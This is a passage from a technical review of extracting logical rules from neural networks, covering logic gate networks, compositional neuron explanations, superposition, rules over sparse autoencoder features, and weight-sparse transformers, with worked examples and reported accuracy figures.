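This formula is as readable as any the method has produced, and it makes real use of graded truth values. Leandro reports that it is 85.0% accurate on the test patients. However, the ten proximal runs in the table all scored 60.0%, so either the formula comes from an additional run or one of the two results is wrong.

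The paper lists 61 test patients, but its 85.0% accuracy matches 51 correct answers out of 60, with 21 of 24 sick patients and 30 of 36 healthy ones classified correctly. Always answering "healthy" would be correct for 36 of 60, which matches the 60.0% in the table. The 85.0% comes from one selected run on a small test set, so it gives little evidence of how often the method finds such a formula.

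All ten proximal runs selected the number of narrowed vessels as an input, which Leandro also takes as a sign of reliability. But if all ten networks gave every patient the same answer, that input had no effect on the diagnosis.

### Learning which gate to use

A different approach makes every neuron so simple that it cannot fail to be a connective. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, give each neuron exactly two inputs and no weights. It computes one of the 16 Boolean functions of two variables. These are the eight that two-input clipped-identity neurons can compute on 0/1 inputs, XOR and its negation, the four literals, and the constants 0 and 1. The connections are random and stay fixed, so training only has to choose the gates:

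1. **Extend the gates to values between 0 and 1.** AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, which are the probabilities of these events if a and b are the probabilities of independent events.
2. **Mix them.** Each neuron has 16 adjustable numbers, which a softmax function converts into probabilities for the 16 gates. The neuron's output is the average of all the gates' outputs, weighted by these probabilities.
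3. **Train by gradient descent.** The mixture changes smoothly with the 16 numbers, so ordinary training works.
4. **Keep one gate.** After training, each neuron becomes its most probable gate.
5. **Count.** The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the class with the most 1s wins.

Suppose a neuron has probability 0.7 for AND, 0.2 for OR and 0.1 for XOR. For inputs 0.8 and 0.5, the gates give 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5, so the neuron outputs 0.51. For inputs 1 and 0, it outputs 0.3 before step 4 and 0 afterwards, because step 4 makes it an AND gate. Petersen and colleagues found that most neurons end up with nearly all their probability on one gate. On the MNIST handwritten digits, step 4 changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

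Step 1 could use the Łukasiewicz connectives instead. One disadvantage is that the conjunction a ⊗ b = max(0, a + b − 1) stays at 0 while a + b is below 1, so its gradient there is zero, whereas the product ab changes whenever either input does, unless the other is 0.

On the three MONKS problems, these networks averaged 100%, 90.9% and 97.7% accuracy with 144, 72 and 72 gates. Their neurons are also connectives, so that restriction does not by itself explain the much lower averages in Leandro's table. The gate networks are larger, can combine many output gates, and do not fix each neuron's connective until training ends.

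### Accuracy and size

The first networks of this kind did well on digits but poorly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) arranges gates in small trees and applies the same tree at every position of an image. According to *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025), one of these circuits reached 85% accuracy with fewer than 29 million gates. The most accurate one has 61 million gates.

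*Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes networks that learn their connections as well as their gates. They reached a similar accuracy with almost 50 times fewer gates, but adding layers soon stopped helping.

*ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained image network with residual connections, layer by layer, with lookup tables, rather than training the gates from scratch. Each table has four 0/1 inputs and stores 16 bits, one for each combination of inputs, so it can represent any Boolean function of four variables. The original weights determine which inputs each table receives. A small version with random connections lost 15.6 percentage points.

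| Network | Data | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections, 2022 | MNIST | 384,000 gates | 98.47% |
| Trained connections, 2026 | MNIST | 16,000 gates | 98.92% |
| Random connections, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million gates | 62.14% |
| Convolutional, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 61 million gates | 86.29% |
| Replaced layer by layer, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 12.8 million four-input tables | 95.66% |

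The last result comes close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, but the network isn't purely Boolean. After each layer, it counts how many tables output 1 and passes the count on as a whole number. When Fojcik and colleagues cut these numbers to a single bit in a small version, accuracy fell by almost five points even after further training, while three bits were enough to avoid any loss. The method is close to decompositional extraction, since it replaces a trained network one layer at a time, but the published scores measure accuracy, not how often the tables agree with the original network.

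Widening a gate network does not necessarily improve it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, compared the small trees of gates within each layer by counting the truth-table rows on which their corresponding gates differ. When they widened the first layer from 128 to 512 trees, and the later layers in proportion, the average difference fell from 3.05 rows to 1.86, meaning that the added trees were increasingly similar to the existing ones. Letting the network select a different group of gates for each image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.56% to 70.28% in one comparison, but adding layers still did not help.

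### Do millions of gates explain anything?

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes such networks as models whose decisions people can interpret directly. People can interpret each gate directly, and substituting the gates into one another gives an exact formula for every output, so no translation is needed. But reading the 61-million-gate circuit at one second per gate would take almost two years.

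Even the small circuits are larger than necessary. With one input for each possible feature value, the correct rule for the third MONKS problem takes three gates: an AND for "green jacket and sword", a NOR for "neither blue nor octagonal", and an OR to join them. The network that Petersen and colleagues trained has 72 gates and still makes mistakes. Some of these gates may not affect the answer, and simplification could remove them, but training does not favour the three-gate version.

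The individual gates also depend partly on chance. Random connections determine which pairs of values a neuron can combine, and many circuits can compute the same function. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether explanations of networks are unique, lists 56 formulas of depth 3 for XOR. A gate in the middle of a trained circuit has an exact formula over the inputs, but that formula may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

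Petersen and colleagues counted the types of gate in each layer of a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 12,000 neurons. AND, OR and their negations were common in the first layer. Many neurons in the middle layers simply copied or negated one input, and the last layer contained mostly XOR and its negation. These counts give some indication of how the network uses its depth, but they don't explain why it classifies a particular picture as a frog. The predicted class depends on which of ten groups of gates outputs the most 1s, so even with a short formula for every gate, explaining a single decision would require comparing ten counts.

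A circuit of fixed gates is more useful as input to a program than as an explanation for a human reader. A satisfiability solver can work on the circuit directly and try to prove, for instance, that no change to a single pixel alters the answer. Such proofs can take exponential time, but they apply to the network that runs, without rounding or approximation.

To give readable results, a network must be small as well as logical. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) trains networks of AND, OR and NOT on tables of medical and industrial data, with a structure that yields if-then rules. Two other papers study only Boolean functions. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) guarantees that each neuron takes at most two values on 0/1 inputs, which neurons in ordinary networks typically do not. Its experiments train on complete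 truth tables, so they test whether the network can represent a function rather than whether it can infer one. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) addresses the harder task of learning from only some of the rows, and allows only networks that exactly compute combinations of AND, OR and XOR.

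## Hidden neurons that stand for no single proposition, 2020 to 2026

When we substitute neurons' formulas into one another, the hidden neurons disappear, so in a small network it does not matter whether they mean anything. In a large network the resulting formula is too long, and we have to stop at formulas over hidden neurons, as *xDNN(ASP)* and *Prophecy* do. These formulas explain little unless we know what each neuron stands for. Many hidden neurons in ordinary networks respond to several unrelated things, and none have names, unlike those in KBANN, which began as named conclusions.

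### Describing neurons by labelled concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, compared neurons with concepts that people had marked in images. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. Each of these neurons has a separate activation at every position in an image. The images came with labels for 1,105 concepts, such as "water", "river" and "blue". For each neuron, the search has four steps:

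1. **Cut off.** Treat the neuron as true at the positions with the highest 0.5% of its activations, and false elsewhere.
2. **Score each concept.** Divide the number of positions where the neuron and the concept are both true by the number where at least one is. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
3. **Extend.** Keep the ten best formulas, join each to further concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and keep the ten best results.
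4. **Stop** at a fixed number of concepts.

One neuron's formula was (water OR river) AND NOT blue. For another, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

The search does not use the weights, so it is pedagogical extraction applied to a hidden neuron. It uses IoU instead of fidelity because the neuron is true at only 0.5% of positions. The formula "false" would therefore have a fidelity of 99.5% but an IoU of 0.

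Even the best formulas overlap little with their neurons, with a mean IoU of 0.059 for one concept and 0.099 for up to ten. If a formula and a neuron are each true at 0.5% of positions and their IoU is 0.099, the formula covers only about 18% of the neuron's active positions. Its fidelity would be about 99.2%, slightly lower than the 99.5% for a formula that is always false.

The score also ignores weaker activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) looks for a separate formula for each range of activation, but these formulas may not match closely either. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), formulas over human-labelled concepts had mean IoUs of 0.08 to 0.12 in four such ranges. The approach also needs images with every concept outlined, which restricts it mainly to convolutional neurons,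 as *CoSy* (2024) points out.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A neuron's formula does not always show which kind it is. One neuron detects vertical rails, but the data set has no label for them, so its formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random mixture.

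In a second network, which judges whether one sentence contradicts another, Mu and Andreas found that accuracy tended to be lower when neurons with well-fitting formulas were active. Some of these neurons had learned shortcuts, such as predicting a contradiction when "man" appears only in the first sentence.

Work on language models also finds rules for only some neurons. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, replaced neurons' activations with a baseline value to find those that affect whether a model succeeds at a task, such as arithmetic. They then looked for rules, built from conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3", that predict when interfering with a neuron changes the result. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found 1,749 influential neurons across six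 combinations of model and task. Only 399 (23%) had a rule whose predictions correlated at 0.7 or higher with the actual changes on new examples.

### Three features in two neurons

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "contains a dog", and the network represents it by a direction, a list with one number per neuron. Because there are more directions than neurons, they cannot all be at right angles, so some overlap.

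Suppose a layer has two threshold neurons, h₁ and h₂, and has to represent three features. We give "dog" the direction (1, 0), "car" the direction (0, 1) and "piano" the direction (1, 1). With bias 0, the neurons respond as follows:

| Image contains | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 0 | 0 |
| a dog | 1 | 0 |
| a car | 0 | 1 |
| a piano | 1 | 1 |

The formula of h₁ is "dog OR piano", which is exact but doesn't match any concept a person would name. The next layer can still separate all three features. A neuron with weights 1 and −1 and bias 0 fires only for the dog, and one with weights −1 and 1 and bias 0 fires only for the car. A neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias −1 fires only for the piano.

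This works only if the features seldom occur together. An image with a dog and a car also gives (1, 1), so the network reports a piano and neither of the things in the picture. Such errors are called interference, and decompositional extraction finds them. The piano neuron computes h₁ AND h₂, and substitution gives

(dog OR piano) AND (car OR piano) = piano OR (dog AND car).

The second term is part of what the network computes, but only because the network has too few neurons. On images that never show a dog with a car, the formula "piano" would have the same fidelity as the full formula. With hundreds of features per layer, an exact formula could contain a great many such terms.

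A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, if two features have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons depend on both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the relative importance of these explanations for polysemantic neurons in trained networks is still unknown.

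The number of neurons a layer needs also depends on how the next step extracts features from it. According to the survey, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². A more elaborate search for the sparsest explanation can recover them with a width that grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

### Computing AND with shared neurons

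Networks can also compute with features in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues study a layer that must provide the AND of every pair of m features. The obvious solution uses a separate neuron for each pair of features x and y, computing max(0, x + y − 1), so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons.

Their construction needs far fewer neurons when m is large and only a few features are active at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features, all with weight 1, and has bias −1. We read x AND y by averaging the outputs of all neurons that receive both x and y.

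Suppose 100 neurons receive both, and five of these also receive z:

- If only x and y are active, each of the 100 neurons outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the average is 1.
- If only x and z are active, the five neurons that receive z output 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.05.
- If all three are active, the five output 2 and the others 1, so the average is 1.05.

A cut-off at ½ gives the right answer each time.

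Every neuron in this layer translates easily into an M-of-N rule, because it is active exactly when at least two of the features in its subset are active. But no neuron's formula is x AND y. That function exists only as an average over 100 neurons, each of which also contributes to many other pairs, so the neurons' separate formulas do not show what the layer is for.

If at most a fixed number of features are active and the readout may be wrong by at most ε, the number of neurons needs to grow only like a power of log m, divided by ε². If the m inputs are in superposition, it grows like √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3). Both numbers are far below the m²/2 neurons of the obvious solution when m is large enough.

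"Large enough" may mean very large, because the first bound contains the eighth power of log m. Shi, Li and colleagues put this factor at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. If we take the constant in the bound to be 1 and allow an error of 0.1, the bound is 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as one neuron per pair of features.

More exact figures exist for the related question of how wide a layer must be for separate threshold neurons to read all the ANDs from it. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give each feature a random direction and let k of the m features be active. For small k and large m, the required width is about 8k·ln m if each reading neuron has its threshold at 1.5, midway between the sums for one and two active features.

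A higher threshold is better, because far more pairs have one active feature than two. With the best threshold, the width falls to about 2k·ln m in the limit. For a million features with ten active, a more detailed formula gives a threshold of about 1.63 and a width of about 1,400. So 1,400 numbers can hold enough information for all 500 billion ANDs, although each AND we want to read still needs its own neuron.

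None of this proves that trained networks compute this way. Shi, Li and colleagues describe experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 features. With the usual squared-error loss, the networks handled half of the features and ignored the rest. A loss that penalised large errors more heavily led the networks to share neurons between features, with five to seven neurons per feature and ten to twelve features per neuron.

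Hänni and colleagues prove that we can read every pairwise AND off a wide enough layer with random weights. A rule extractor that searches hidden activations for logical combinations can therefore find ones that do not affect the network's answer.

### Rules over recovered features

If features are the meaningful units, we could use them instead of neurons as the variables of our formulas. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. For the layer with the dog, the car and the piano, an ideal dictionary would contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), possibly scaled to different lengths.

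*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that most such features seem to correspond to concepts, such as "Rwanda", rather than propositions. This is easy to fix for rule extraction, because "the feature Rwanda is active at this word" is either true or false.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues extract rules of this kind from the weights of GPT-2 small, an early language model. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network whose attention heads let each word collect information from earlier words. They describe each head's input and output with sparse features. A typical rule is "if the current word is 'then' and an earlier word is 'If', the output feature is active". An output feature's description is an OR of such ANDs, so it is a DNF over features.

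Each candidate rule has two scores computed from the weights. One measures how strongly the current word's feature attends to the earlier word's feature, and the other measures how much the earlier feature raises the output feature. A rule qualifies if both are positive. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the descriptions were worse in later layers.

These rules miss the competition between words for attention. A word's attention weights over all earlier words add up to 1, so a higher weight on one lowers the weights on the others. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, after "://" and "com", but the word "twitter" suppresses it by drawing attention away, so the correct rule needs a NOT. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common this is, from over a quarter of the features to a majority. Some features also depend on how often a word has occurred,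 which no rule about a single earlier word can express.

The test was also fairly easy. For each feature, Friedman and colleagues compared the 100 passages that activated it most strongly with 100 that did not activate it. They left out passages that activated it weakly, where a rule is most likely to fail.

*J-Miner* (2026), by Gao, Huang and colleagues, instead looks for one short rule for a whole classifier. The classifiers are language models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, further trained for a single task such as detecting spam. The method takes its variables from a "lens" that estimates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce. For example, the variable "bad" is true if "bad" ranks among the top words at any position of the text in the chosen layers. J-Miner selects 16 variables and fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's answers. One is a Boolean formula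 with at most five literals. The other is a weighted sum with a cut-off, which is a threshold neuron with 16 inputs.

The table gives the fidelity on new texts for the 0.8-billion-parameter classifiers. For comparison, it includes a weighted sum of 16 words that occur in the text itself, and the result of always giving the more common answer.

| Task | More common answer | 16 words in the text | Boolean formula | 16 internal variables |
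|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |

The method also works with a sparse autoencoder's features in place of the lens. In a comparison, mean fidelity was 91.7% with the autoencoder, 89.9% with the lens, and 68.0% with words in the text. A handful of internal features can therefore predict most of a classifier's answers, which would be hard to achieve if the features were arbitrary.

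The variable names are less reliable than the fidelity suggests. On average, less than 10% of a variable's activations occur in texts that contain the word it is named after. For example, the lens detects "amazing" at "soooo" in "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". A formula that contains the literal NOT amazing is therefore easy to misinterpret, even though it looks simple.

Rules can have high fidelity to a classifier even when some of their variables have the wrong values. The J-Miner researchers trained a small separate network to predict the 16 variables from the text and left the weighted rules unchanged. The network predicted all 16 correctly for only 18% of texts, yet the rules' mean fidelity to the classifier rose from 88.8% to 91.1%.

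Texts that a classifier got wrong are a harder test of the weighted rules, which gave the same wrong answer on 66.2% of 281 such texts. When the researchers kept the variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers, the figure was still 63.7%. Most of the shared mistakes thus seem to come from the variables.

### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder does not reproduce activations perfectly, so even an exact formula over its features would describe the reconstruction instead of the network. Shi, Li and colleagues collect several measurements of what the reconstruction misses. Sparse autoencoders for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in one layer's activations. In a study of an 18-layer model, 39% of the influence traced from input to output passed through the unexplained remainder. The two figures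 measure different things, but both allow for conditions that no rule over the features could contain.

Different dictionaries of features can reconstruct the same activations perfectly, so perfect reconstruction does not show which features are the right ones. Suppose all activations in a layer are positive multiples of (1, 0). A dictionary with that single direction reconstructs them, and so does one with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), because 5/6 of each adds up to (1, 0). *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct such activations without error if the autoencoder may use at least two directions at a time. Rules written over different dictionaries would then have different variables.

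In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered all the true features, and most of the directions they learned were far from any true feature. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings, so other settings might do better.

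*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tests how well 15 dictionaries can steer the output of a model of astronomical images. All 15 did better than a random direction, but changing only the random starting point of training moved the score by up to 18.4 percentage points. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would do well.

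Some scores hardly depend on the learned directions. Shi, Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders with directions held close to their random starting values, or with half of their weights frozen at those values, scored 0.87 on a test of how well a verbal description predicts a feature's activity. Fully trained ones scored 0.90. However, in another study, which tested whether editing features changes a model's behaviour as intended, frozen directions did much worse than trained ones. So training does find something useful, but a readable label is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

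### Training with few connections

We can also change the network so that its own neurons are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

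They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron is positive for both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and amounts to the rule "if the string began with a double mark, end it with a double mark; otherwise, end it with a single mark".

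The researchers chose the three circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes it as difficult to keep these models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

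Later work has examined other sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million weights, up to 90% of them zero, that predict steps in computer-checked proofs. As its title states, conclusions about circuits depend on the extraction method, so sparse weights do not remove the problem of choosing one, which also arises with sparse autoencoders.

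Even a neuron with a clear meaning may not stand for a proposition. In another circuit, a value represents how deeply the current list is nested, and the model uses it to choose between one closing bracket and two. The model computes this value by averaging over all preceding words, so the same nesting gives a smaller value in a longer text. From this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets. A true-or-false variable "the list is nested" would not capture this error, which depends on how large the value is.
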